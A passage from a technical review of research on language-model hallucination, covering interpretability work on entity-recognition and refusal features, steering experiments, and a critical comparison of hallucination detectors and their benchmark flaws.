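In another test, the researchers altered the model's weights so that no layer could write along the unknown-entity direction, and refusals fell sharply. This is arguably better evidence than the steering result, because it shows that refusals in ordinary runs depend on this direction, whereas strong steering shows only that the direction can force a refusal.

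The pushes were strong, at around twice the overall size of the activations they changed, and the result was sensitive to their strength. When asked about Leo Barnhorst, a player unknown to Gemma 2 2B, the model invented a birthplace, Berlin, without steering. At a strength of 200, it declined to answer. At 500, it described him as a professional soccer player, and at the highest strengths its replies were garbled.

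The effects were also weaker in the larger models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama, adding the known-entity direction did not reduce refusals.

Ferrando and colleagues then examined how the features affect recall. Language models use units called attention heads to copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. When Gemma 2 completes a fact about a person, early layers gather the parts of the name at its last token. In later layers, certain attention heads move facts from that token to the position where the model writes its answer. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one such head promotes "Clippers" and "Raptors", the names of two of his teams.

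These heads attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity direction reduced their attention even to known names, and adding the known-entity direction increased it for unknown ones. So the features seem to control whether the model looks up facts about a name, as well as whether it declines to answer.

The researchers also steered with ten random features for comparison. The known-entity feature raised attention significantly more than the random feature in all ten comparisons for both Gemma models and in seven of ten for Llama. The unknown-entity feature lowered attention significantly more than the random feature in nine of ten comparisons for Gemma 2 2B and all ten for Llama, but in only one of ten for Gemma 2 9B. The second-best unknown-entity feature in Gemma 2 9B did so in nine of ten, so the result depends on which feature is used.

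### Declining by default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how such features affect one another in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder, with 30 million features, to approximate part of the model's computation. This let them graph, for a given prompt, which features raise or lower others on the way to the output. Since the graph describes a simplified copy of the model, they tested the main conclusions they drew from it by changing the features in the model itself.

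#### An unknown name

In one test, the researchers asked the model which sport Michael Batkin plays, and it did not recognise the name. When they gave it only the start of a sentence to complete, outside a chat, it answered "Pickleball", but in a chat it apologised and declined to answer.

The graph for the chat contains a group of "can't answer" features that lead to the apology. Features that are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant switch this group on, so the model declines by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen the effect. A competing path from sports features favours naming a sport but is too weak to prevent the apology.

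#### A known name

When the question is about Michael Jordan, features tied to him activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model replies "Basketball".

Lindsey and colleagues confirmed this by changing the activity of the known-answer features. When they boosted these features in the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed them in the Jordan question, it sometimes gave replies such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

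#### A familiar name with missing facts

The most informative case for hallucination is a request to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. The model replied with "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When asked to name a paper by Josh Batson, one of the Anthropic researchers who ran the study, the model declined.

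Several of the known-entity and known-answer features from the Jordan question were active for Karpathy, though more weakly. The model recognised his name, which partly suppressed the default refusal, but it lacked the fact it needed. Once it started to answer, a famous paper on the right subject was a plausible guess. When the researchers suppressed the known-answer features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

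This explains why models tend to decline questions about invented works but answer wrongly about real, obscure ones, as in the experiment by Fan and colleagues. Recognition and knowledge usually go together, and the errors occur when a model recognizes a work but lacks the facts needed to answer.

A larger model may know more facts, but it may also recognise more names it knows little about. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a test of hallucination in code, compared two sizes of gpt-oss, a family of open models from OpenAI. The larger model made things up on 26% of prompts about well-known theoretical impossibilities, compared with 30% for the smaller one, but it did no better on prompts with plausible names that nobody had published (80% compared with 79%). The test did not examine activations, so something other than name recognition may have caused these errors.

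#### How complete the explanation is

Some of the interventions did not work as the graph predicted. Boosting the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question, and the changes that did work were large compared with the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method also takes the model's attention as given, so it could not have revealed the effect on attention that Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma. The graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are successes.

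### Whether other models work the same way

In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) found nearly the opposite arrangement in Qwen3-1.7B. Kazei uses "confabulation" for any confident wrong answer, whether or not it changes when the question is repeated. The model answered 235 of 784 questions correctly and 402 wrongly, and declined 147. All the declined questions were about events after its training data ended, and nearly all the questions about such events mention a year. The model declined none of the 296 questions about earlier facts, although it got more than half of them wrong. In this model, declining seems to depend on a cue about dates, and there is no sign that failing to recognise a name is enough to cause it.

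Kazei then searched a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features for ones that distinguish refusals from wrong answers. One feature, number 2191, was active on every refusal and on 49% of the wrong answers. It makes the model more likely to produce the word "As", which begins phrases such as "As of my knowledge cutoff". Kazei found no comparable feature for wrong answers. The best candidates marked the topic or the phrasing of the question.

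Kazei concludes that Qwen3-1.7B tries to answer by default and that declining is the special state. If so, the model gives a wrong answer when it follows this default and the fact is missing, and there may be no "hallucination feature" for a detector to find. This conclusion is tentative because the autoencoder captured only about half of the variation in the activations, and the other half could contain such a feature.

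Kazei groups Gemma 2 with Claude as models that decline by default. The experiments by Ferrando and colleagues only partly support this. The known-entity feature barely reduced Gemma's refusals, but removing the unknown-entity direction reduced them a lot. This suggests that Gemma declines when something signals that a name is unknown.

The default probably depends on how developers train a model to decline. Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B all answered 30% to 32% of Kazei's questions correctly. But of the questions about recent events that each model didn't get right, Llama declined 97.5%, Qwen declined about a third, and Gemma fell in between. So a check built on one model's known-entity features may have no equivalent in another model with similar knowledge.

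### Features and neurons as detectors

Ferrando and colleagues also looked for features that predict errors in questions the model attempts. They took Gemma 2B, an earlier chat model, removed the questions it declined, and compared features just before the answer began. The best one is active on text about undisclosed or undetermined facts, such as a news report that the cause of a fire "remains under investigation". Used alone as a detector, it had an AUROC of 0.73. That is respectable for a single interpretable feature, but near the bottom of the 0.72 to 0.82 range that Orgad and colleagues' probes reached at the same stage on other models and questions.

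Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, combined 100 features in one detector for Gemma-2-9B. They first looked for the layers where features differ increasingly between true and false answers, which were layers 23 to 35 of 42. Within these layers, they scored each feature by how much it favours a wrong token over the correct one:

C = a × (effect on the wrong token − effect on the correct token)

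As before, a is the feature's activity. If a is 2, and each unit of activity raises a wrong year's score by 0.5 and lowers the right year's by 0.1, then C = 2 × (0.5 + 0.1) = 1.2. The researchers kept the 100 features with the highest values of C out of 131,072 and trained a linear probe on them. This step needs examples with known correct answers, but the finished detector does not.

The table gives the AUROC on HaluEval (the question set used for training) and on trivia questions the detector had not seen. HaloScope is another detector that applies a small trained classifier to activations.

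| Detector | HaluEval | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| HalluSAE | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| HaloScope | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| SAPLMA | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.63 | 0.72 |

The large gain over HaloScope on familiar questions nearly disappears on trivia. It is also unclear how much the features contribute, because Chen and colleagues did not compare them with a linear probe on the ordinary activations of the same 13 layers. The paper gives two accuracies for HalluSAE on HaluEval, 82.8% and 85.6%, so a difference of 0.01 means little.

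The features make some errors easier to interpret. One accompanied errors in which the model kept giving 1993 as the year, and another accompanied errors such as confusing Tesla with Edison. Chen and colleagues describe the features as causing these errors, but did not test this by changing the features.

#### Neurons in medical models

In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied neurons, the individual units in a layer, in three medical models and one general model. They say an earlier paper, *H-Neurons*, reported that fewer than 0.1% of neurons can predict hallucinations. In the models they studied, the signal was spread across many more neurons. Choosing the most informative neurons helped only when the probe used fewer than about 50. With a few hundred, randomly chosen neurons did just as well.

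However, the researchers pooled four sets of medical questions with very different error rates. Meditron-7B was wrong on 71% to 74% of questions in the two sets based on medical exams, but on only 5% to 35% in the two based on research abstracts. A probe could score well on the pooled questions just by recognising which ones come from exams. The last column of the table gives the AUROC of a detector that does only this, calculated from the paper's error rates.

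| Model | Best-layer probe | 500 random neurons | Recognising exam questions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.64 |

For Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, most of the apparent signal could come from the type of question, which a probe could probably detect from almost any few hundred neurons. Meditron's probe reached only 0.58 and 0.61 on the two exam sets separately. The result for Llama is more convincing because its probe did much better than the type of question can explain, and random neurons still matched it.

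### Why steering has not corrected wrong answers

If the direction a probe finds helped cause a wrong answer, pushing the activations the opposite way might produce the right one. *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested this on seven models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, ranging from 117 million to 7 billion parameters.

Each model answered 500 trivia questions. The researchers computed the average difference between the activations for right and wrong answers, at the layer where their probe worked best. They then repeated the questions and added this direction only at the position just before the first token of the answer, at six strengths from −3 to +3 standard deviations. None of the models' original wrong answers, about 2,400 across all models, became correct at any strength. Steering at the last layer didn't work either.

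Roy and colleagues suggest that the direction may accompany errors without causing them, or that their intervention may have been too limited. There are good reasons to take the second explanation seriously. A change at one position directly affects the first token, but the model computes new activations for every later token and can return to its original answer. Ferrando and colleagues steered at several positions, and probably much more strongly relative to the activations than a shift of three standard deviations. Kazei also found that an average difference of this kind reflects the topic of the questions as well as the property of interest.

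Roy and colleagues report that steering corrected 0% of errors even when the models sampled their answers at a temperature of 0.7. This is suspicious because many errors change from run to run, so sampling alone should correct some of them. Either the steering damaged the answers or the test missed some corrections, so the result is weak evidence about what steering can do.

Vankadaru and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Changing the neurons most associated with errors shifted the medical models' output by 0.012 on average, compared with 0.008 for random neurons, a difference that was not statistically significant. Stronger changes did not help. None of the 16 combinations of model and question set showed a significant benefit, although some had fewer than 50 wrong answers to test. The researchers changed only one layer at a time, so this test is limited too.

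Kazei's experiments show more clearly what steering can and can't change. They used a single push before the first token, but along a direction that separates refusals from wrong answers. The table shows results for Qwen3-1.7B on 30 questions for each original outcome. The push away from refusal was about 1.2 times the size of the activations, and the push toward it was about 0.9 times.

| Original outcome | Measured after steering | Pushed away from refusal | No push | Pushed toward refusal |
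|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | Opens like a refusal | 0% | 10% | 97% |
| Wrong answer | Is a refusal | 10% | 0% | 30% |
| Refusal | Is a refusal | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| Refusal | Is a wrong answer | 77% | 0% | 0% |
| Correct answer | Is still correct | 93% | 100% | 57% |

After the push, almost every answer that had been wrong began like a refusal, but only 30% ended as one. In the rest, the model wrote an opening such as "As of 2024" and then gave an answer. Inserting the opening words without changing the activations had about the same effect, so in this model the direction seems to control little beyond the first word. Pushing the other way mostly turned refusals into wrong answers, which suggests that the model had not been withholding facts it knew. Kazei also tried a direction that separates correct answers from the others and found no sign that it supplied knowledge.

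Steering a model to decline is easier than steering it to answer correctly, because the same few words can decline any question but each question needs its own answer. Roy and colleagues added one fixed direction to every question, and a fixed direction cannot supply a different fact for each one. At most, it can make the model use a fact it already has. GPT-2 Small got only 13% of the trivia questions right, so it probably didn't have the facts to answer most of them.

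Steering is more likely to correct errors on questions that the model can answer. Roy and colleagues cite Inference-Time Intervention, a 2023 method that pushes activations toward truthful answers to improve accuracy on TruthfulQA. A model may well have learned both the misconception and the truth for the questions in that benchmark. The errors that Simhi and colleagues collected would also make a fairer test of steering, since the models answered the same questions correctly under another prompt. Neither Roy and colleagues nor Vankadaru and colleagues separated such errors from those caused by missing knowledge.

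### What the mechanism adds in practice

The main practical use is a check before the answer starts. The known-entity and unknown-entity features can be read as soon as the model has processed the name in the question, whereas sampling and output confidence need at least part of an answer. A system could respond to a warning by searching the web or declining to answer, before the user sees a false answer. Roy and colleagues recommend this use for probes too, even though output confidence was the better detector in their larger models. The early signal they found was weak, with an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.66 in the models above 1 billion parameters.

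A trained probe can make the same check and doesn't require a sparse autoencoder. Ferrando and colleagues did not compare their features with a probe trained on the same activations, and HalluSAE outperformed an existing detector by about 0.01 on unfamiliar questions. So far, the research on mechanisms has produced little measured improvement in detection. Steering every answer toward refusal is not a good substitute for a detector, because in Kazei's test it also eliminated almost half of the model's correct answers.

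The explanation is useful mainly because it predicts which errors a detector will miss. If a detector depends on whether a name is familiar, it will miss false claims about famous people. The known-answer features were active for Karpathy, but more weakly than for Jordan, so a detector might use their strength to identify cases where the model has learned a name but not the fact in question. Lindsey and colleagues observed this difference in a single pair of prompts and did not measure how well it predicts errors across many questions.

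## Whether detectors work outside the tests they were built on

Most of the results so far come from researchers testing their own detectors on questions they chose. In 2026, several groups instead ran many existing detectors on the same answers. Many detectors did much worse than in the papers that introduced them, but the groups disagree about which ones still work. Much of the disagreement seems to come from differences in how the groups obtained their answers and labels.

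### Prompts that contain the answer

Hussain and Kantarcioglu ran 22 detectors on Llama-3.3-70B with six sets of questions, and a few of them on 11 other models. Eight of the 22 are their own, including DRIFT, a linear probe on the differences between a model's activations at several layers, so the comparison isn't fully independent. But they checked their own high scores as closely as everyone else's.

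The main problem they found affects four of the six sets, including the widely used HaluEval. Each HaluEval question comes with a correct answer and a false one, and in the version they tested, the prompt contains both. If the question is who painted *The Night Watch*, the prompt might include both "Rembrandt" and "Vermeer painted it in Delft", so the model never has to recall the painter. A probe can score well by learning how the two kinds of answer differ in wording, for example if the false ones tend to be longer.

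A score based only on word overlap with the reference answer, with extra weight for rare words, measures how much the wording alone reveals about whether an answer is hallucinated. Its AUROC was 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on legal questions, 0.71 on medical questions and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. DRIFT had an AUROC of 0.96 on HaluEval, slightly lower than this score, which doesn't use the model at all. When the model wrote fresh answers to the HaluEval questions, DRIFT's AUROC fell to 0.62.

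The flaw also changes which detector looks best. SAPLMA, the early classifier by Azaria and Mitchell, scored only 0.54 on HaluEval but tied with DRIFT at 0.91 on another test set, HaluBench.

The word-overlap score is weaker evidence of the flaw than it looks, and the fall from 0.96 to 0.62 is better evidence. The published formula compares the false answer with the correct one, which gives a single number per question and can't separate true answers from false ones. Presumably the researchers compared each answer with the correct one, which a real detector doesn't have. An answer that shares no words with the correct one is usually wrong, so a high score is partly to be expected.

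Despite that fall, detectors can work on HaluEval questions if the prompt leaves out the answers. When Li and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B write its own answers to these questions, both SAPLMA and output confidence reached 0.80.

### Conflicting results on HaluBench and RAGTruth

Hussain and Kantarcioglu base their main conclusions on two datasets that they describe as freshly generated. HaluBench covers questions from several fields, with labels from an automated judge. For RAGTruth, human experts labelled answers based on supplied documents. The table gives the AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B.

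| Detector | TruthfulQA | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRIFT | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| SAPLMA | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| Variance of activations over ten answers | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| P(True) | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Output confidence | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Word overlap | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |

On HaluBench, the two probes trained with labels did far better than output confidence or repeated answers, and both averaged 0.88 over the 12 models. On RAGTruth, almost every detector scored close to chance. With 500 answers, a detector that guesses would usually score between 0.45 and 0.55.

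However, the paper's results for both sets are inconsistent. According to the text, every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but the table gives 0.78 for the variance of activations. If the table is right, RAGTruth isn't the unsolved problem the paper describes. A diagram also shows a word-overlap score of about 0.50 on the two freshly generated sets, while the table gives 0.77 for HaluBench.

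The models tested on HaluBench may not have written the answers themselves. The paper lists exactly 250 true and 250 false answers, although 12 models answering freely would make different numbers of errors. It also reports a score of 0.97 on HaluBench for a detector that it describes as working only when the prompt contains the answer. Most likely, the answers came with the data set and the models only read them, so the probes would be judging text written by someone else. Obeso and colleagues found that their probes can do this, which is useful, but it is only weak evidence that a model's activations reveal its own errors.

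The near-chance results on RAGTruth also didn't recur when Li and colleagues had models write their own answers to its prompts. SAPLMA scored 0.78 with Llama-3.1-8B and 0.76 with Qwen3-14B, and output confidence scored 0.71 and 0.74. The labels also differed, because they came from a language model rather than human experts. An expert may mark a long answer as false because of one unsupported detail, and a probe that averages activations over the whole answer could easily miss that detail.

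The variance-based detector ranked TruthfulQA's answers backwards, with an AUROC of 0.27. Hussain and Kantarcioglu attribute this to TruthfulQA's false answers being popular myths, which a model repeats with little variation. The way they split the data into training and test sets could also produce such a result. TruthfulQA supplies one true and one false answer per question, and both get the same variance because it is computed from the model's own ten answers. If the true answer is in the training set and the false one in the test set, the probe learns to associate that variance with truth and misclassifies the false answer.

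### Sixteen detectors on models' own answers

OpenHalDet avoids the problem of supplied answers by having each of its four main models, which have 3 to 14 billion parameters, write its own. Its 17 data sets cover questions, summaries, maths, code and other tasks. GPT-4o-mini compared every answer with the reference answers and labelled it correct, hallucinated or an abstention, and OpenHalDet then dropped the abstentions. Detectors that need repeated answers all used the same five samples.

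The table gives the AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B and then for Qwen3-8B.

| Detector | Questions | Supplied documents | Summaries | Maths | Code | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.81 / 0.81 | 0.78 / 0.73 | 0.67 / 0.65 | 0.83 / 0.75 | 0.71 / 0.60 | 0.93 / 0.90 |
| Output confidence | 0.76 / 0.67 | 0.71 / 0.69 | 0.64 / 0.55 | 0.78 / 0.63 | 0.64 / 0.58 | 0.83 / 0.79 |
| Model's judgement of its own answer | 0.72 / 0.77 | 0.73 / 0.57 | 0.64 / 0.60 | 0.80 / 0.77 | 0.69 / 0.65 | 0.63 / 0.79 |
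| SelfCheckGPT, inference version | 0.74 / 0.63 | 0.71 / 0.68 | 0.64 / 0.59 | 0.81 / 0.68 | 0.55 / 0.59 | 0.66 / 0.62 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.63 / 0.59 | 0.51 / 0.61 | 0.52 / 0.52 | 0.51 / 0.58 | 0.67 / 0.64 | 0.60 / 0.58 |

SAPLMA is the best of these five in most columns, but it had the advantage of being trained on 60% of each data set and tested on other answers from the same set. The other four need no training, and their ranking depends on the model. On ordinary questions, output confidence scored higher than the model's judgement of its own answer with Llama, but 0.10 lower with Qwen. None of the five works well on summaries.

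Some detectors in the comparison were trained differently from the originals. Li and colleagues trained their semantic entropy probe on labels for whether answers were false, so its score of 0.81 on Llama's answers to questions doesn't measure the probes that Kossen and colleagues trained to predict disagreement. They also used such labels to train MIND, a classifier on activations that its inventors trained without them. On TruthfulQA with Llama-3.3-70B, their MIND scored 0.83, while the version that Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained without labels scored 0.53. The two comparisons also used different answers, but much of that gap probably comes from the labels.

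The lowest scores are also too high. Li and colleagues looked at the test labels before deciding whether a high detector output meant "true" or "false", so no detector could score below 0.5. One set of coding problems has only 33 test answers, so under this rule a detector that guessed at random would average about 0.59 on it.

The rule also hides detectors that work backwards. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested six detectors on 600 answers from four models with at most 3 billion parameters, and three of the detectors, including semantic entropy, tended to give correct answers the higher risk scores. The test and the models are small, so this is weak evidence about these detectors in general. But someone who installs a detector has to decide in advance whether a high score means a hallucination, and a detector whose scores reverse on new data does more harm than one with random scores.

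### Why the studies disagree about output confidence

Roy and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about probes. On 500 trivia questions, output confidence beat their linear probe for all five models with at least 410 million parameters. For Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 0.752 against the probe's 0.671, and for Pythia-6.9B, 0.761 against 0.660. (The paper's abstract and text give larger gaps for these two models, 0.087 and 0.157, than its table, where they are 0.081 and 0.101.)

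The next table shows this result beside the other two comparisons. The row for Qwen2.5-7B comes from Roy and colleagues, the row with supplied answers from Hussain and Kantarcioglu, and the rest from Li and colleagues. The probe is SAPLMA in every row except the first.

| Model and questions | Source of the answers | Output confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, trivia | The model | 0.75 | 0.67 |
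| Llama-3.1-8B, trivia | The model | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, trivia | The model | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | The model | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, TruthfulQA | The model | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, TruthfulQA | The data set | 0.51 | 0.75 |

The type of question explains part of the disagreement. Output confidence works well on trivia because the answer is usually a short name, and a model that hasn't learned the answer spreads its probability over several names. On TruthfulQA, a model can give a popular myth a high probability. Testing only on trivia therefore overstates how well output confidence works on other questions.

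Test results also depend on who wrote the answers. When a model is given a supplied answer, the probabilities partly measure how likely the model was to produce those words. A true answer in an unusual style can therefore get a lower probability than a false one in a familiar style. This is probably why output confidence was near chance on all six sets in PARALLAX, and users can learn little from that result about a model's confidence in its own answers.

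The probe in the first row may also have been weak. Roy and colleagues read activations only from just before the response and from its first few tokens, while Orgad and colleagues found the strongest signal at the exact answer, which may come later. The small training set is a less likely cause, since Hussain and Kantarcioglu's probes came close to their best performance with 250 labelled answers.

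Tests also differ in how they label answers. Roy and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched a reference exactly, apart from capitals, punctuation and articles. "The city of Paris" is wrong if the reference is "Paris". Such labels can raise or lower a detector's score if the detector responds to how the model phrases its answers. GPT-4o-mini, used as a grader, can recognise a paraphrase, but it also makes mistakes.

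Even random labelling mistakes bring every detector closer to 0.5. If half the answers are false and a share e of the labels is wrong at random, then

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (1 − 2e)

When one label in ten is wrong, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 scores 0.74, and a perfect detector scores 0.90. Part of the difference in AUROC between two studies can therefore come from label errors, even if the detector works equally well in both.

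### Why semantic entropy's results vary so much

Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 in the *Nature* study by Farquhar and colleagues but only 0.625 on questions with Llama-3.1-8B in OpenHalDet. One difference is that the *Nature* study used ten samples and OpenHalDet used five. But SelfCheckGPT scored 0.74 on questions with the same five samples, and 0.81 on maths, where semantic entropy scored 0.51, so the samples contained a signal that this version of semantic entropy missed.

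Long answers are a more likely cause. Li and colleagues describe weighting each sampled answer by its total probability, without the length adjustment that Farquhar and colleagues used. Suppose one answer has 40 tokens and another has 50, and the log probability averages −1 per token in both. The adjustment would give them equal weight. Without it, their total log probabilities are −40 and −50, so the shorter answer is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as probable and gets over 99.99% of the weight. The entropy is then almost zero, even if the answers contradict each other.

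Grouping answers by meaning also gets harder as they get longer. Farquhar and colleagues had models answer in a single sentence. Two step-by-step solutions to a maths problem can reach the same result by different routes, and a small inference model may not classify them as equivalent. The score of 0.51 on maths is therefore weak evidence against semantic entropy as its inventors used it, but it does show that a simple version of the method can fail on a new task.

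PARALLAX provides even less evidence about the original method, because it trained a small network to predict semantic entropy from activations instead of scoring answers by semantic entropy itself. This network scored 0.54 on TruthfulQA. Semantic entropy depends only on the question, so it is the same for the true and the false answer that TruthfulQA supplies. Even a perfect measurement of it would have an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on such pairs.

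### Detectors and admitted uncertainty

A detector can also score well by flagging answers that already express uncertainty. In October 2026, Kim and colleagues tested how far this happens, using Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on trivia and SimpleQA. They sorted wrong answers by how the model answered the same question under other prompts and settings. They call the middle row of the table below "confabulation", using the word in their own sense.

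The table gives averages for seven detectors based on uncertainty. The last two columns come from a version of the test in which one of the instructions invited the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher means more suspect.

| What happens under other prompts and settings | Average score | Missed | Average score, doubt invited | Missed, doubt invited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
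| At least one correct answer | 0.43 | 36% | 0.42 | 36% |
| Never correct, never any doubt | 0.54 | 34% | 0.42 | 50% |
| Never correct, but doubt at least once | 0.61 | 23% | 0.57 | 31% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that these detectors respond most to expressed uncertainty, and recommend reporting it separately from hallucination.

The result is less damaging to detectors than this suggests. Without the invitation, only 2% of the wrong answers fell into the group with doubt, too few to raise a detector's overall score much. The share was 32% with the invitation. The seven detectors' average scores also varied widely, with standard deviations of about 0.2 to 0.3, so the gap of 0.15 between the groups may not hold for a given detector.

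More importantly, each label applies to a question, but the detectors score individual answers. A question goes into the last group if the model expresses doubt under any prompt, but the detectors scored only the answer to the original prompt, which the model may have given with full confidence. Flagging that answer would help the reader. On this reading, detectors work best on questions where the model would have expressed doubt if asked to. Instructing or training the model to express doubt could then catch many of the same errors without a detector.

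A detector would help most with errors that survive every rewording and show no sign of doubt. When the instructions invited doubt, the seven detectors missed half of these errors, which made up only 4% of all wrong answers. Detectors that read internal signals did better on errors that no rewording corrected than on errors that some rewording corrected. This fits the view that activations reveal errors that the text does not, but the evidence comes from only four methods.

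### Moving a probe to a new data set

Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained DRIFT on each of their six sets in turn and tested it on the other five. The 30 results average 0.50, the same as guessing. The best result, 0.73, came from training on HaluEval and testing on HaluBench. Training on RAGTruth instead gave 0.31, so the probe ranked most answers the wrong way round.

They write that probes transfer well between datasets of the same kind, and give transfer from HaluEval to HaluBench as their example. But they classify these as different kinds, with HaluEval's answers supplied in the prompt and HaluBench's freshly generated. The example makes more sense if both datasets are the same kind, which would fit the other signs that HaluBench's answers aren't freshly generated.

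Their transfer test also puts the probe at an unfair disadvantage. When trained and tested on the same set, DRIFT scored 0.80 on HaluBench and 0.64 on HaluEval, compared with 0.91 and 0.96 in the main results. On medical questions, legal questions and RAGTruth, it scored below 0.5 even when trained on the same set, so it hadn't learned an ability to detect errors there that could transfer to other sets.

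Other probes, which Obeso and colleagues trained on long answers, transferred much better. They clearly beat output confidence on medical answers, trivia and maths. Their training data covered many subjects, while in most of its tests DRIFT was trained on a few hundred answers to one kind of question. Varied training data may matter more than the probe's design.

In their comparison, Li and colleagues always tested probes on the kind of question the probes had been trained on. With Llama-3.1-8B, SAPLMA's lead over output confidence on questions was only 0.05. Orgad and colleagues found that probes rarely beat output confidence on an unfamiliar task, so a lead that small could easily disappear when users ask a new kind of question.

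### What a fair test needs

The model under test should write the answers itself, from a prompt that doesn't contain the correct one. Even then, a probe may learn to recognise a style of writing. The probe could be compared with a classifier trained on the same labels but only on the text of the question and answer. This would be a fairer check than word overlap with the correct answer, because the classifier has no information that the probe lacks. If the probe does no better than the classifier, reading the model's activations has added nothing.

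Researchers should keep all answers to the same question together, in either the training data or the test data, and some test sets should be unlike anything in training. They must fix the score's direction and the threshold before looking at the test labels. They should also report results separately for each test set, to avoid the pooling problem in Vankadaru and colleagues' medical test. Cherif found that the share of hallucinated answers differed 37-fold between subject areas.

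People should check a sample of the labels, and answers in which the model declines or hedges should be a separate group. Li and colleagues removed abstentions, but their instructions to the judge covered only answers in which the model says it doesn't know, so a hedged answer could still count as a hallucination.

Many published tests are also too small to show which of two good detectors is better. The 95% interval for SAPLMA's score on Llama-3.2-3B's answers was 0.81 to 0.84 with 1,964 trivia answers, 0.68 to 0.82 with 154 TruthfulQA answers, and 0.56 to 0.94 with 33 coding answers. Comparing two detectors on the same answers removes some of this uncertainty, but with only a few dozen answers, a lead of 0.05 is still weak evidence that one detector is better.

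Among the larger comparisons, OpenHalDet uses fresh answers but doesn't test its probes on unfamiliar data sets, while PARALLAX tests transfer but mostly uses supplied answers. Obeso and colleagues tested their probes on both fresh answers and unfamiliar tasks, and the probes still did well. But they had built those probes themselves, and their labels contained errors.

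## Whether detectors still help as models improve

Better models could make a detector less useful in two ways. The remaining errors may be harder to tell from true answers, or there may be too few of them to justify wrongly flagging some true answers. So far, detectors that compare repeated answers seem to lose accuracy on larger models, while probes mostly keep theirs. The falling number of errors affects every detector.

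### Small and large models compared

Obeso and colleagues ran the same detectors on two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The table gives the AUROC for each, with the smaller model first.

| Detector | Trivia | Long factual answers | Medical answers | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | 0.90 → 0.81 | 0.76 → 0.71 | 0.65 → 0.64 | 0.71 → 0.78 |
| Spread of next-token probabilities | 0.94 → 0.84 | 0.74 → 0.71 | 0.67 → 0.65 | 0.78 → 0.69 |
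| Semantic entropy | 0.91 → 0.81 | 0.72 → 0.71 | 0.65 → 0.60 | 0.85 → 0.79 |
| Linear probe | 0.92 → 0.95 | 0.85 → 0.87 | 0.86 → 0.87 | 0.85 → 0.86 |
| LoRA probe | 0.97 → 0.98 | 0.89 → 0.90 | 0.90 → 0.91 | 0.88 → 0.88 |

On trivia, the three detectors that don't read activations each scored about 0.1 lower on the 70B model than on the 8B model, while the linear probe scored 0.03 higher. At a 10% false positive rate, semantic entropy caught 75% of the 8B model's false answers and 55% of the 70B model's. The linear probe caught 76% and 86%, so its advantage over semantic entropy grew from 1 percentage point to 31. On long texts the changes were smaller and less consistent, and semantic entropy's recall on long factual answers rose from 27% to 39%.

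Semantic entropy misses consistent errors, and these make up a growing share of errors as models get larger, which could explain the fall on trivia. The probes that Tan and colleagues trained depend less on the kind of error, with an average AUROC of 0.91 on errors that vary and 0.81 on consistent ones. If the share of consistent errors rose from a quarter to a half, the probes' AUROC would fall only from about 0.88 to 0.86, while semantic entropy's would fall by about 0.1. The probes did worse, especially on consistent errors, when Tan and colleagues trained them on trivia and tested them on science questions, or the reverse, averaging 0.89 on errors that vary and 0.75 on consistent ones.

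*Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) offers a similar explanation. Weaker models tend to guess more randomly when they hallucinate, so a stronger model's false answers can have lower semantic entropy. To address this, the paper pools answers from different models, which are less likely to make the same mistake. Pooling helped more reliably as the models in the group got stronger.

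The probes' scores may have risen slightly because a larger model knows more, so its activations separate real facts from invented ones more clearly. When Obeso and colleagues applied each model's probe to text from other models, probes on larger models did better on text from every model. But every probe did worse on text written by larger models, which the researchers attribute to that text containing true facts that smaller models never learned. When a probe checks its own model's text, these two effects work against each other, and in the scores above they seem to roughly cancel out.

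Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested pairs of models from three families. SAPLMA is the early classifier on activations, and SelfCheckGPT compares repeated answers.

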